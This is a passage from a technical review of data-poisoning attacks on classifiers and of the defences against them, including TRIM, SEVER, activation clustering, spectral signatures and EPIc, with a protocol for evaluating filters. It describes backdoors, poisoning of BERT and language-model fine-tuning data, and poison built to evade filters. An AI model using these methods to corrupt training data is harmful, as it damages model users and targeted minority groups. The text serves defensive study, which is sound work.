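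The theorem also doesn't rule out detecting that something is wrong. The learner in the model must label every group 0 or 1, but a real pipeline can flag a group for review. An even split of labels looks strange in a dataset where other groups have 2% noise. The attacker would need an α of 49 instead of about 1 to make the poisoned group look as clean as the others, with 98% of its labels wrong. Flagging helps much less when labels vary naturally. Many groups in the census data contain both high and low earners, so an even split there may be genuine.

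Real networks also don't make all-or-nothing decisions about groups. For a group with clean labels, the model predicts no damage at α = 0.5 and complete failure at α = 2. In the label-flipping experiments on the small CIFAR-10 network, damage instead rose gradually with α, so the network was more vulnerable than predicted at low α and less vulnerable at high α.

Linear models on census data fit the theorem's model even less well. In the theorem's model, attacking a group with clean labels takes about γn poison points, so the group's attack difficulty should be close to its weight. Rose, Suya and Evans compared two groups of women in clerical jobs. One took more than five times the predicted amount of poison, and the other nearly twice. These groups share most of their features with other people in the data, so a linear model can't change its predictions for them alone.

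### What counts as a group

The bound n/k depends on the number of groups, which the data alone don't determine. The benchmark experiments use 7,000 training photographs from UTKFace. Dividing them by race and age gives up to 20 groups, and with 20 the bound is 350 poison points. Dividing the same photographs into 100 clusters lowers it to 70, and treating each photograph as its own group lowers it to 1. The bound is therefore meaningful only if k reflects how the learner divides the data, and neither Jagielski and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues measure this for a deep network.

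Real groups also overlap. Poison aimed at Black women with a high-school education adds wrong labels to the larger groups of women and of high-school graduates, where correct labels still far outnumber the wrong ones. The model doesn't describe how a learner would combine the conflicting labels from these overlapping groups.

The restriction to two labels is less limiting. With more classes, the attacker picks one wrong label and needs it to outnumber the correct one. The formula a − b + 1 still applies, with b as the number of examples that already have the chosen label. The two worlds then differ in which of those two labels is correct.

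Confusion about groups also helps explain the theorem's most obvious conflict with experiments. In the model, the smallest group takes the fewest poison points, and once α exceeds 1, a group with clean labels fails completely whatever its size. Yet accuracy on the smallest annotated groups that Gupta and colleagues tested barely changed with twice as many wrong labels as right ones, most likely because the networks didn't treat those people or comments as a separate group. Feldman warns that subpopulations depend on how the learner represents the data and needn't match human categories.

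A comparison across datasets supports the same conclusion. Gupta and colleagues report that a group with 3% of the training data could lose up to 80 points in UCI Adult, where the defining features are columns in the table. The maximum loss was about 35 points in CivilComments and 25 in CelebA, where the model has to infer the features from text or pixels. This is only loose evidence, since one CivilComments group with about 2% of the data lost 79 points on average.

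Even where the theorem holds, the smallest group isn't an especially good target. Breaking a group with weight γ takes about γn poison points and makes the model wrong on a share γ of future inputs. Each poison point therefore causes errors on about 1/n of future inputs, whichever group the attacker chooses.

### Limits on fair learning

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved a related result without assuming local dependence. In their set-up, chance selects each training example with probability β, and an adversary who knows everything about the data and the learner can replace the selected ones with anything. They measure unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. If the smaller group makes up a share γ of the population, then in the worst case, with probability at least 1/2, the learner's unfairness exceeds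 that of the best available classifier by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\beta}{2\gamma(1-\gamma)(1-\beta)},\;1\right\}$$

With 1% corruption and two equal groups, this is 2 percentage points. It rises to nearly 11 percentage points if the smaller group is 5% of the population.

Konstantinov and Lampert's proof also uses two distributions. They differ only on two rare kinds of input, where the labels and group membership are exchanged. The adversary replaces the data points selected for corruption with their versions from the other distribution, so the corrupted data look the same in both cases. The learner must choose between two classifiers, each better for one of the distributions, and more data doesn't help it tell which distribution it has.

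They also prove that the adversary can make a classifier less fair without reducing its accuracy, so an operator who tracks only accuracy would not notice the attack. In some problems, any learner will, with probability at least 1/2, return a classifier that is as accurate as possible but has an unfairness gap at least β/(2γ) larger than necessary, up to a maximum of 1.

The ratio β/γ is the amount of corrupted data relative to the size of the smaller group, which is essentially what α measures. So the minimum harm here is about α/2.

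This result is broader than the one by Jagielski and colleagues because it applies to every learner, but it is also more artificial because it depends on a specially constructed choice between two classifiers. If the learner could also choose a classifier that gives everyone the same answer, it could achieve perfect fairness, but that classifier would be useless. The adversary can also falsify group membership, which ordinary label flipping doesn't do. Konstantinov and Lampert also show that, with enough data, some learners keep the harm within a constant multiple of these limits. Despite the name "impossibility theorem", a small amount of corruption relative to the smaller group therefore does limited harm when such a learner is used.

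### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The conjecture by Wang, Levine and Feizi linking an input's vulnerability to how hard it is to learn would also, if true, limit every defence. The formal version in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* assumes an attacker who knows the data distribution and can both insert and remove examples. If the most efficient learner needs s clean examples to predict an input correctly with some fixed probability, changing on the order of N/s examples in a training set of N should reduce any learner to random guessing on that input. The intuition is that if one example in s is poisoned, a sample large enough to learn from will usually contain a poisoned example.

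In the mixture model, the conjectured limit matches the theorem's bound up to a constant factor. If the labels of other groups carry no information about a group with weight γ, the learner has to see at least one of its members, which takes about 1/γ examples. The conjectured limit is then about γN poison points.

Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for a task very close to this one, with m equally common inputs whose labels are unrelated. Learning that task takes on the order of m examples, and on the order of N/m poisoned examples defeat any defence. They also proved it for a task in which each class forms one perfectly recognisable cluster, and for classes that follow simple bell-shaped distributions. All these proofs exclude learners with built-in answers. In the task with unrelated labels, swapping two labels on every training example of an input must also swap them in the learner's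 predictions for that input. The same exclusion of outside knowledge makes worlds A and B indistinguishable.

A result about any two distributions supports the general claim. If Δ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event, a learner needs on the order of 1/Δ clean examples to tell them apart, and an attacker can make them look alike by changing about Δ·N of the N training examples. When the distributions differ only in the label of one group, and that group's labels have no noise, Δ is the group's weight.

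*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* raises the objection that poison for one input may not work on another. This objection doesn't apply within the mixture model, because all members of a group share one prediction, but it still applies to real groups.

If the conjecture is right, the way to make a learner tolerate more poison is to reduce the number of clean examples it needs. Halving that number could at best double the poison it can withstand. For a rare group, this means using what the model has learned from other groups, which makes the model harder to poison but also more likely to be wrong about the group when it really is different from the others.

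## Testing data-sanitisation defences

Developers who suspect poison can try to filter it out before training. Jagielski and colleagues tested their attack against five published filters. Two of these become the same algorithm, TRIM, when applied to a neural network. TRIM and another filter, SEVER, often reduced the damage, but activation clustering and spectral signatures hardly helped.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes how data-sanitisation defences generally work. The developer fits a detector to the whole training set, scores how unusual each example looks, discards the highest-scoring share of each class, and trains the model on the rest. Because the detector is also fitted to the poisoned data, the poison can change which examples it treats as unusual.

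### TRIM: removing high losses

TRIM assumes that poison fits the model badly. For n clean points and m poison points, Jagielski and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. Train a model on all n + m points.
2. Compute the loss of every point, including any discarded in an earlier round.
3. Keep the n points with the lowest losses and retrain on them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the kept set stops changing, or stop after five rounds.

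The method comes from *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper by Jagielski, Oprea and others, who designed it for linear regression under availability attacks. Its guarantee shows why it may not protect a group. Let ρ be the number of poison points divided by the size of the whole clean training set, so that ρ = αγ. The best solution to TRIM's problem fits some set of (1 − ρ)n clean points nearly as well as a model trained only on clean data fits all n. Its average squared error on those points is at most 1/(1 − ρ) times the clean model's loss, or 1.25 times with 20% poison. (TRIM may not find this best solution, but in most of the paper's experiments its error came within 1% of the clean model's.)

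The guarantee doesn't cover the other ρn clean points, the same number as the attacker added. The targeted group has γn clean members, so once α reaches 1 the uncovered points can include the entire group, and a model that fails on every member can still satisfy the guarantee.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, proposed almost the same algorithm, ITLM (which Jagielski and colleagues write "ILTM"), to handle wrong labels, unsuitable images in the training data of image generators, and backdoors. They observed that early in training, networks are more accurate on clean examples than on corrupted ones. For linear models with errors only in the outputs, they prove that each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, until ordinary noise dominates. But the proof requires every subset as large as the kept one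 to contain enough information to estimate all the parameters. A small group with a feature of its own breaks this condition, because dropping the whole group leaves no data for estimating that feature's effect.

### How TRIM can discard the true data

Jagielski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a logistic regression model and three groups of 20 points. They add 30 poison points to one group, which makes 60% of its labels wrong, and the trained model tends to predict the wrong label for that group. The TRIM defence then removes the clean data and keeps poison points, and the retrained model is worse than the undefended one.

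For example, suppose the model can't tell the attacked group's points apart and gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6. A poison point then has a loss of −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51 and a correctly labelled point a loss of −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If the model fits the other two groups well, the attacked group's 20 correctly labelled points have the highest losses in the dataset. TRIM has to discard 30 points, so it drops those 20 and ten others. That leaves at least 20 poison points and none of the group's correctly labelled points. Rescoring in the next round doesn't help, because the retrained model fits the discarded points even less well.

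With ten poison points (α = 0.5), the same calculation gives the wrong label a probability of one-third. Each poison point then has a loss of 1.10 and each true point a loss of 0.41, so TRIM removes the poison.

Shen and Sanghavi prove a related result for data that mix several linear relationships. Training converges towards one of these relationships if the model starts close enough to it and the algorithm keeps fewer points than the number that follow it. The starting point therefore determines which relationship the model learns, whether the points that follow it are genuine or poisoned.

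### SEVER: removing unusual gradients

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, start from the idea that outliers can only shift a model far if their gradients are large and point in a common direction. SEVER trains a model, computes the gradient gᵢ of each example's loss, and finds v, the direction in which the gradients vary most. The outlier score is

$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2$$

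where ḡ is the average gradient. The filter removes high-scoring examples, retrains, and repeats. The theory requires a randomised cut-off, but in the experiments Diakonikolas and colleagues simply removed a fixed share of the examples each round, separately for each class when classifying.

Running SEVER repeatedly matters because early rounds can miss some of the poison. In tests on spam with 3% poison, six of 48 attacks got past two rounds. The model had classified some of the poison points correctly, so their gradient was zero. Removing the other poison made these points detectable, and after a third round the error was at most 7.4% in all six cases.

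SEVER's guarantee extends to neural networks, but it concerns the average loss over all data. Suppose a share ε of the training data is corrupt, and the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then finds parameters at which the gradient of the true average loss is no larger than about σ√ε, apart from training error. A group that makes up 0.5% of the data contributes only 0.005 times its own average gradient to that gradient. At α = 1, ε is also about 0.005 and √ε is about 0.07. Ignoring constants, the group's own gradient could therefore be around 14σ, and the model badly wrong about the group, without violating the bound.

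SEVER can fail in the same way as TRIM, and Jagielski and colleagues report that it behaves similarly in the example with 30 poison points. The correctly labelled points push the model with a strength of 0.6, and the poison pushes the opposite way with a strength of 0.4. SEVER squares these values, which removes the sign, so the correctly labelled points get higher scores than the poison.

### Results for TRIM and SEVER

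Jagielski and colleagues tested both filters on UTKFace clusters, training only the last layer of VGG-16. Each cell lists the target damage in percentage points without a defence, then with TRIM, then with SEVER. Groups are ranked separately for each α, so a column may not show the same group at every α.

| α | Most damaged group | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 → 1 / −2 | 12 → 12 / 13 | 12 → 3 / 8 | 12 → −7 / −1 | 13.0 → 2.3 / 4.5 |
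| 1 | 26 → 16 / 21 | 18 → 18 / 10 | 18 → 15 / 2 | 14 → 6 / 4 | 19.0 → 13.8 / 9.3 |
| 2 | 48 → −2 / 17 | 31 → 6 / 17 | 29 → 19 / 18 | 24 → 26 / 18 | 33.0 → 12.3 / 17.5 |

TRIM reduced the damage in nine of the 12 cases and SEVER in 11. In the most damaging case, TRIM cut the damage from 48 points to −2, though in another it raised it slightly, from 24 to 26. Jagielski and colleagues write that the damage stayed about the same or rose "for many of these attacks", which understates how often both filters helped.

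The results also don't follow the pattern of the three-group example, where TRIM should succeed at α = 0.5 and fail at α = 2. This is probably because only the last layer was trained. Correctly labelled photographs from other groups then help the model classify the targeted group correctly, so poison can have a high loss even when it outnumbers the group's clean members. This influence between groups, which helps TRIM, also makes some groups hard to poison, and the impossibility theorem assumes it doesn't exist.

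The test was easier than real use, partly because the filters received the exact number of poison points, which a developer wouldn't know. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) tested TRIM with estimates of the poison share from 0% to 10% and found that its success depended heavily on an accurate estimate. A low estimate left poison in, and a high one removed useful clean data. Picking the most damaged groups also makes the filters look more effective, because it probably inflates the damage measured before filtering.

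TRIM was much less useful on film reviews at α = 2. It didn't reduce the damage to the small BERT model, and reduced the damage to the fully trained one by only about 8%.

### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) describes a filter designed for backdoors with triggers. A backdoored network may classify both a stop sign with a sticker and an ordinary speed limit sign as "speed limit", but it does so for different reasons, so its internal activations should differ. The filter trains a network on the untrusted data, records the last hidden layer's output for every example, compresses these outputs, and uses k-means to split each class into two clusters.

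K-means produces two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the developer needs a rule for judging them. Chen and colleagues suggest three:

- Retrain without the suspicious cluster and see how the new model classifies it. The cluster counts as poison if more of its examples get some other single label than get their own.
- Compare the sizes. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, while poison formed a smaller cluster.
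- Measure how clearly the clusters separate, using a standard statistic called the silhouette score.

The clustering has no mathematical guarantee. In tests on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, it separated poison from clean data more than 99% of the time. Chen and colleagues also report success with classes made up of several subpopulations, but the poison in those tests still carried triggers.

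Spectral signatures, from Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, uses the same score as SEVER, with each example's internal representation in place of its gradient. The developer supplies an upper bound on the number of poison points. The filter removes one and a half times that many from every class, always taking the highest scores, and the developer retrains from scratch. The guarantee applies if the poison makes up a share ε of its class and the average representations of poison and clean data, μ_W and μ_D, are far enough apart:

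$$\lVert\mu_D-\mu_W\rVert^2\;\ge\;\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here σ² bounds the variance of each kind of data in every direction. Tran and colleagues' smallest attacks added 250 images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, for which the condition requires a distance of about 11σ. For a UTKFace attack with 40 poison points in a class of roughly 3,500, it requires about 23σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may work at shorter distances. Small attacks are still harder to detect this way.

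Jagielski and colleagues tested both filters on the most damaged cluster in each dataset. Damage is again in percentage points.

| Dataset and model | Filter | α | Poison found | Training set removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer trained | Activation clustering | 1 | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| UTKFace, last layer trained | Spectral signatures | 1 | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
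| IMDB, BERT fully trained | Activation clustering | 2 | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| IMDB, BERT fully trained | Spectral signatures | 2 | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

A filter that removed 15% of the data at random would find about 15% of the poison. Compared with random removal, spectral signatures found about three times as much poison on UTKFace and slightly less on IMDB. Activation clustering found nearly four times as much on UTKFace and about one and a half times as much on IMDB.

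On UTKFace, activation clustering removed all of the roughly 40 poison points, but they made up only about 2% of the approximately 1,800 photographs it discarded. The retraining rule would probably not have flagged a cluster like that, because nearly all its members had the right label. The filter also caused 3.8% collateral damage. Removing all the poison still left 18.8 points of target damage, which must come from the loss of clean data or from noise in a very small test group.

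The spectral-signatures result on UTKFace looks contradictory, since the filter removed nearly half the poison and the damage rose. If R is the share of the poison that a filter removes and C the share of the group's clean members, the poisoning rate after filtering is

$$\alpha_{\text{after}}=\alpha\cdot\frac{1-R}{1-C}$$

If the filter removed 15% of the group's clean photographs, the same share as it removed overall, then α fell from 1 to about 0.65. If it removed 60%, then α rose to about 1.4. Jagielski and colleagues don't report C, so the increase in damage could have a real cause or be noise.

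These weaknesses had already appeared with backdoors, which, unlike flipped-label poison, use a trigger. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures found none of the 100 poisoned images for most pairs of classes, even when the defender knew which class was poisoned, apparently because the poisoned images' representations were too close to those of clean images. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes the same limitation for activation clustering when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel.

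### Attacks designed to pass a filter

None of these tests used poison designed to evade the filter. Koh and colleagues had already tested such poison in availability attacks on linear classifiers. They tried five filters, which discarded points with high loss, points far from their class average (measured in two ways), points far from their nearest neighbours, and points that didn't fit the main directions of variation. Existing attacks failed against these filters, but new attacks designed to evade them used 3% poison to raise the error from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB.

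Poison points placed close together look normal to a nearest-neighbour filter because each has the others nearby. To defeat loss filters, Koh and colleagues first chose a harmful model and then searched for poison points that it would fit well, so those points had a low loss once training reached that model. The attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the filter, which makes this a worst case.

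A subpopulation attack has some of these advantages without extra work. Its poison is concentrated in one region, among real members of the group, and has a low loss once the model leans towards the wrong label. However, *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* points out that the flipped-label attacks Jagielski and colleagues mostly used are relatively weak. A filter that stops them may still fail against stronger poison.

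### Later defences and evaluations

Few later defences have been tried on subpopulation attacks. One that has is *UTrace* (2024), which is for settings where many data owners train a model together without showing each other their data. At several points during training, the system saves a compressed gradient for every example. After someone reports a misclassification, it measures how closely each saved gradient points in the same direction as the gradient for the misclassified input. It then averages each owner's k highest scores and ranks the owners by the result. Using only the top k stops an owner from hiding a few poison points among thousands of clean ones. The method assumes that fewer than half the owners are malicious, and it depends on someone noticing that the model is failing on the group.

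Recent evaluations on other attacks show that filters differ widely in how much poison they find and how much clean data they remove. *TraceGuard* (2026) compares filters on 19 attacks against models that process images and text together. Its own method found 98.4% of the poison on average and removed 5.4% of the clean data, while the best competing filter found 46.9% and removed 23.0%. Results also varied a lot between attacks. CLIPScore, a simple measure of how well a caption matches its image, found all the poison in one targeted attack but only 36.5% across all 19.

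Even 5.4% could be too much for a small group. It is more than ten times the size of a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, so an overall figure can't rule out that the filter deleted the whole group. (The next section looks at why filters tend to remove data from minorities.)

In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) require a filter to stop the attack, keep accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data, and discard few examples. They cite an earlier comparison in which several filters that use no trusted data did worse than random selection under at least one attack. SAGE instead uses a small set of examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned, and flags training images that resemble the poisoned ones. Against three clean-label attacks on single CIFAR-10 images, it found at least 480 of 500 poison images and discarded under 2% of the data.

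Trusted examples provide outside information that the two-worlds argument leaves out. But SAGE compares images without using their class labels. A correctly labelled photograph of an older man looks no different from a mislabelled one, so SAGE would probably flag both or neither in a label-flipping attack. Adapting it to detect label flipping would mean comparing labels as well.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) applied 11 defences, including activation clustering and spectral signatures, to fine-tuning data for language models and found that none reliably removed the poison.

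### A protocol for testing a filter

Most published results omit at least one number that an evaluator needs. The following runs on a private copy of the pipeline supply the missing numbers. Each needs at least five random seeds, and all should use the same test data.

| Training data | Filtering | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | Baseline accuracy for every group |
| Clean | The filter | Harm from the filter when there is no attack |
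| Poisoned | None | Damage before the defence |
| Poisoned | The filter | Damage after the defence |
| Poisoned | Random removal of equally many points | Whether the filter does better than simply discarding data |

Measuring how much poison the pipeline can tolerate is also useful. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) does this for a speech-command classifier with "oracle filters", which use the true poison labels to leave a set number of poison points, in powers of two from 1 to 8,192. If the damage disappears once only 20 points remain, a filter doesn't need to find every poison point. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) similarly aims to remove enough poison to make the attack inert.

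For each filter, the evaluator should report:

- The share of the poison found, next to the share of the whole training set removed.
- The share of clean data removed from every group, with the targeted group listed separately, and α before and after filtering.
- Target damage and collateral damage before and after, both measured against the unfiltered clean model, with an interval that reflects both the seeds and the size of the test group.
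- The settings, including any estimate of the amount of poison. If the filter needs such an estimate, the evaluator should repeat the test with half and double the true number.
- Results for many groups, including some chosen at random, and for several values of α.
- Results for at least one attack that takes the filter into account, for example by using only those poison points that a copy of the filter lets through.

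A reasonable pass mark, set before testing, is that the upper end of the interval for remaining target damage is below the largest loss the operator can accept, in every group tested and at every realistic α. The clean run must meet the same limit, so that the filter doesn't harm a group without an attack. The pass mark shouldn't include the share of poison found, because activation clustering found 100% on UTKFace and would still fail if the limit were five points. A filter that found 60% could pass if the remaining poison did no harm.

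Tests on small groups will often be inconclusive. For a group of 35 test photographs with a true accuracy of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about ten points either side, so a test that size can't confirm that the remaining damage is below five points. With 400 photographs, the interval shrinks to about three points either side. When a group is too small, the evaluator should collect more labelled test examples or record the result as inconclusive. When many groups are tested, a few may fail by chance, so the evaluator should repeat those tests with new random seeds and test examples held back for the purpose before rejecting the filter.

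## Why filters that remove poison also remove minority data

Filters tend to delete genuine data from small groups because rare examples and poison points have similar effects on training. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on a water background, so a network learns to rely on the background. It then gives the label "waterbird" a low probability both for a mallard in a forest, which is correctly labelled, and for a sparrow in a forest that an attacker has labelled "waterbird". Both photographs have a high loss and an unusual gradient, which TRIM and SEVER respectively use to detect poison.

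Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (ICLR 2024) studied two consequences of the resemblance between poison and data from rare groups. Methods meant to help rare groups give more weight to hard examples, which could strengthen poison. Filters remove hard examples, which could make a model worse on rare groups.

### Methods that boost rare groups also boost poison

Just Train Twice (JTT) and GEORGE are both methods for improving worst-group accuracy without group annotations. JTT briefly trains a heavily regularised model and treats the training examples that model misclassifies as if they came from rare groups. It then trains a second model on a dataset that repeats those examples, 100 times each in the Waterbirds experiments. GEORGE clusters its first model's internal representations within each class and treats the clusters as groups. Its second round of training concentrates on whichever cluster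 has the highest loss.

For the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues added images of landbirds on land, mislabelled as waterbirds, until they made up 2% of the training set. The table shows which images JTT repeated. The image counts are estimated from the percentages.

| Images | In the training set | Share repeated | Number repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 98 | 98.2% | 96 |
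| Waterbirds on land (rarest group) | 56 | 94.6% | 53 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 38.7% | 71 |
| Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water | 4,555 | 4.8% | 219 |

The gap between 98.2% and 94.6% is two photographs in a group of 56, so it isn't good evidence that JTT selects poison at a higher rate. But JTT clearly doesn't separate poison from waterbirds on land, and it repeated nearly twice as many poison images.

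The researchers tested GEORGE only against a backdoor. GEORGE's smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poison, 93.4% of the waterbirds on land, and 12.5% of the images from the common groups.

### How much stronger the attacks became

When JTT repeated the poison, the subpopulation attack on Waterbirds lowered accuracy on the targeted group by 31.4% relative to an unpoisoned model. In a control experiment, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues left the poison in the training set but stopped JTT from repeating it, and accuracy fell by 0.8%.

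The attack targeted the largest group in the dataset, so α was only about 0.03 before JTT. Counting every repetition as a separate example raises α to between 0.4 and 2.8, depending on how many of the 219 repeated images from common groups show landbirds.

This attack would be easy to notice because overall accuracy was 66.0%, compared with 90.8% in the control. If the test set has the same mix as the validation set, where 39% of the images show landbirds on land, the targeted group accounts for at most 12 points of that 25-point difference. The rest must come from lower accuracy on the other groups.

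The effect was harder to notice on CelebA. With ordinary training, the subpopulation attack lowered accuracy on its target by at most 0.3%, even at 2% poison. With JTT, the drop was 6.3% at 0.5% poison, 14.1% at 1% and 46.8% at 2%. At 1% poison, JTT still had a worst-group accuracy of 77.9%, far above the 45.0% from ordinary training, so a developer would have had good reason to think JTT was working.

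AFR, a later method that retrains only the last layer and gives poorly classified examples more weight, also strengthened the attack. At 1% poison, it raised the drop from 5.3% to 14.4%. (The text says that this experiment used MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, while the table's caption says CelebA. The baseline accuracies don't match the other CelebA results, so the text is probably right.)

The rise in attack success from 0% to over 97% in the paper's abstract is for a backdoor on CelebA. The increases were smaller on Waterbirds, where JTT raised the backdoor's success rate from 0.5% to 20.4% and GEORGE raised it from 0.4% to 15.8%. For gradient matching with five target images, JTT raised success from 13.3% to 20.0%, or from two hits to three out of 15 over three runs.

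### The impossibility result for loss-based methods

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, poison has a higher loss than genuine examples from any group. Their proof uses four groups, one for each combination of two classes and two values of a second attribute, such as land and water. Let p_g be the average probability that the first model gives to the correct label in group g. If an attacker flips the labels of points from that group, the model gives the new labels an average probability of 1 − p_g.

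The attacker chooses the group that the model finds easiest, where this average is p_max. The proof assumes that p_max is larger than the average probability the model gives to flipped labels in any group, which is the same as

$$p_{\max}>1-p_{\min}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 1-p_{\max}<p_{\min}$$

By the inequality on the right, the poison's labels get a lower average probability than the true labels of even the hardest genuine group. This is the paper's lemma, and it only rearranges the assumption. The researchers justify the assumption on the grounds that a realistic attacker can add only a few wrong labels. That makes a high p_max plausible, but the assumption also requires that p_min isn't too low. If p_max is 0.95 and the model gives the correct labels in a rare group an average probability of 0.03, the assumption fails and the rare group's labels get a lower average probability than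 the poison's.

The theorem extends the result from averages to individual examples. Let μ_p and μ_c be the average probabilities for the poison and for a genuine group, and suppose that both vary around their averages with the same standard deviation σ. For a randomly chosen poison point and an independently chosen genuine one,

$$\sigma\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\epsilon}}-1}\cdot\frac{\mu_c-\mu_p}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad\Pr[\text{the poison point has the higher loss}]>1-\epsilon$$

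The proof takes the midpoint between the two averages and uses Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that a quantity falls far to one side of its mean. The poison point has the higher loss if it falls below the midpoint and the genuine point falls above it.

The condition on the standard deviation σ is strict. If the averages are 0.05 and 0.30, σ must be at most 0.03 for a 90% guarantee and at most 0.08 for a guarantee above 50%. Predictions within a real group usually vary much more, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

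The theorem shows that a rule that boosts every example above some loss will boost poison along with the rare group. It doesn't show that loss can't separate the two. If poison reliably has the higher loss, a developer could in principle discard the examples with the highest losses and boost those just below. In practice the two ranges overlap, and the developer wouldn't know where to put the cut-off between them.

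The attacker's choice of group mattered in the experiments too. On CelebA with JTT, backdoor poison succeeded 97.7% of the time when made from non-blond men, the easiest group, and 0.1% of the time when made from blond men, the hardest. But the attacker didn't need to know this, because poison made from either whole class, without regard to groups, succeeded over 90% of the time.

### What EPIc removes

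EPIc filters out training examples with isolated gradients instead of those with high losses. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, designed it mainly for clean-label attacks such as gradient matching. The poison images start from different photographs, and their gradients take different paths towards the target's, so the gradients of the effective ones end up far from those of their own class and from each other. When the network was trained from scratch, only about 8% of the gradient-matching poison images were responsible for the attack's success.

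After a few epochs of normal training, EPIc repeats these steps:

1. In each class, choose a set of medoids, examples whose gradients represent those of the examples around them.
2. Assign every example to the medoid with the most similar gradient.
3. Drop any medoid to which no other example was assigned, and continue training.

Yang and colleagues prove that training on the remaining large clusters closely resembles training on all the data. Like SEVER's guarantee, their result applies to the data as a whole, to which 56 of 4,795 photographs contribute little.

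In the tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, EPIc removed poison and the rarest group at similar rates. By the time it had removed nearly all the poison, it had also removed most of the rarest group. It removed a smaller share of landbirds on water and far less of the common groups.

To measure the harm, the researchers compared EPIc with a version that could not remove any under-represented images. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with the standard deviation over three runs.

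| Data and attack | Rare groups protected | Normal EPIc |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, subpopulation attack | 59.1% ± 3.0 | 55.3% ± 3.2 |
| Waterbirds, backdoor | 59.0% ± 2.5 | 55.8% ± 6.0 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching | 50.2% ± 2.0 | 43.5% ± 7.8 |
| 10% of CelebA, backdoor | 54.8% ± 3.2 | 40.5% ± 4.5 |
| 20% of CelebA, backdoor | 52.3% ± 1.6 | 43.1% ± 5.5 |
| 50% of CelebA, backdoor | 50.3% ± 1.9 | 46.4% ± 2.8 |
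| All of CelebA, backdoor | 45.9% ± 5.8 | 43.6% ± 3.0 |

The drop from 55% to 41% reported in the abstract is the largest in the table and comes from a backdoor experiment on a tenth of CelebA. The gap shrinks steadily as the dataset grows, perhaps because rare examples are less isolated when there are more of them, and with all of CelebA it is small enough to be noise. Under the subpopulation attack, the loss was about 4 points, which is also not much larger than the variation between runs. But all the differences are in the same direction, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

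It's also unclear whether EPIc prevented any damage from the subpopulation attack. Attack success was close to zero with EPIc, but the same attack did almost no harm on Waterbirds when JTT did not repeat the poisoned examples. The experiment could have shown a benefit only if the poison worked against an unfiltered model.

Overall accuracy was a poor warning sign because it never fell by more than 1.2 points in the first four experiments in the table. For this reason, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, recommend reporting both attack success and defence performance for each subgroup.

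Defences for federated learning had larger and much noisier effects. One defence limits the influence of unusual updates by taking the median of the participants' updates for each parameter instead of the average. Compared with averaging, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 23.7 points and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. Trimmed mean discards the most extreme values before averaging, and SparseFed keeps only some of the parameter changes. These two defences lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 to 55 points and overall accuracy by 11 to 19 points.

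A filter built for privacy has the same bias. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) describes a filter that removes training examples a model might reveal too much about. On ColoredMNIST, a set of tinted handwritten digits, it removed minority images more often and lowered accuracy more on the minority groups. Without the filter, a planted minority example had an estimated privacy loss of at least 1.145, compared with 0.043 for a planted majority example. This fits Feldman's account of memorisation, in which a model depends heavily on single examples from rare groups.

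### Combining the two kinds of method

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tried using EPIc to identify examples that JTT should not repeat. They tested this on Waterbirds with a backdoor and stopped EPIc at different epochs because it flags more images the longer it runs.

| EPIc stopped at | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Not used | 78.0% | 20.4% |
| Epoch 3 | 76.5% | 14.8% |
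| Epoch 5 | 73.4% | 6.7% |
| Epoch 7 | 42.3% | 0.9% |
| Perfect detection of poison | 81.4% | 0.5% |

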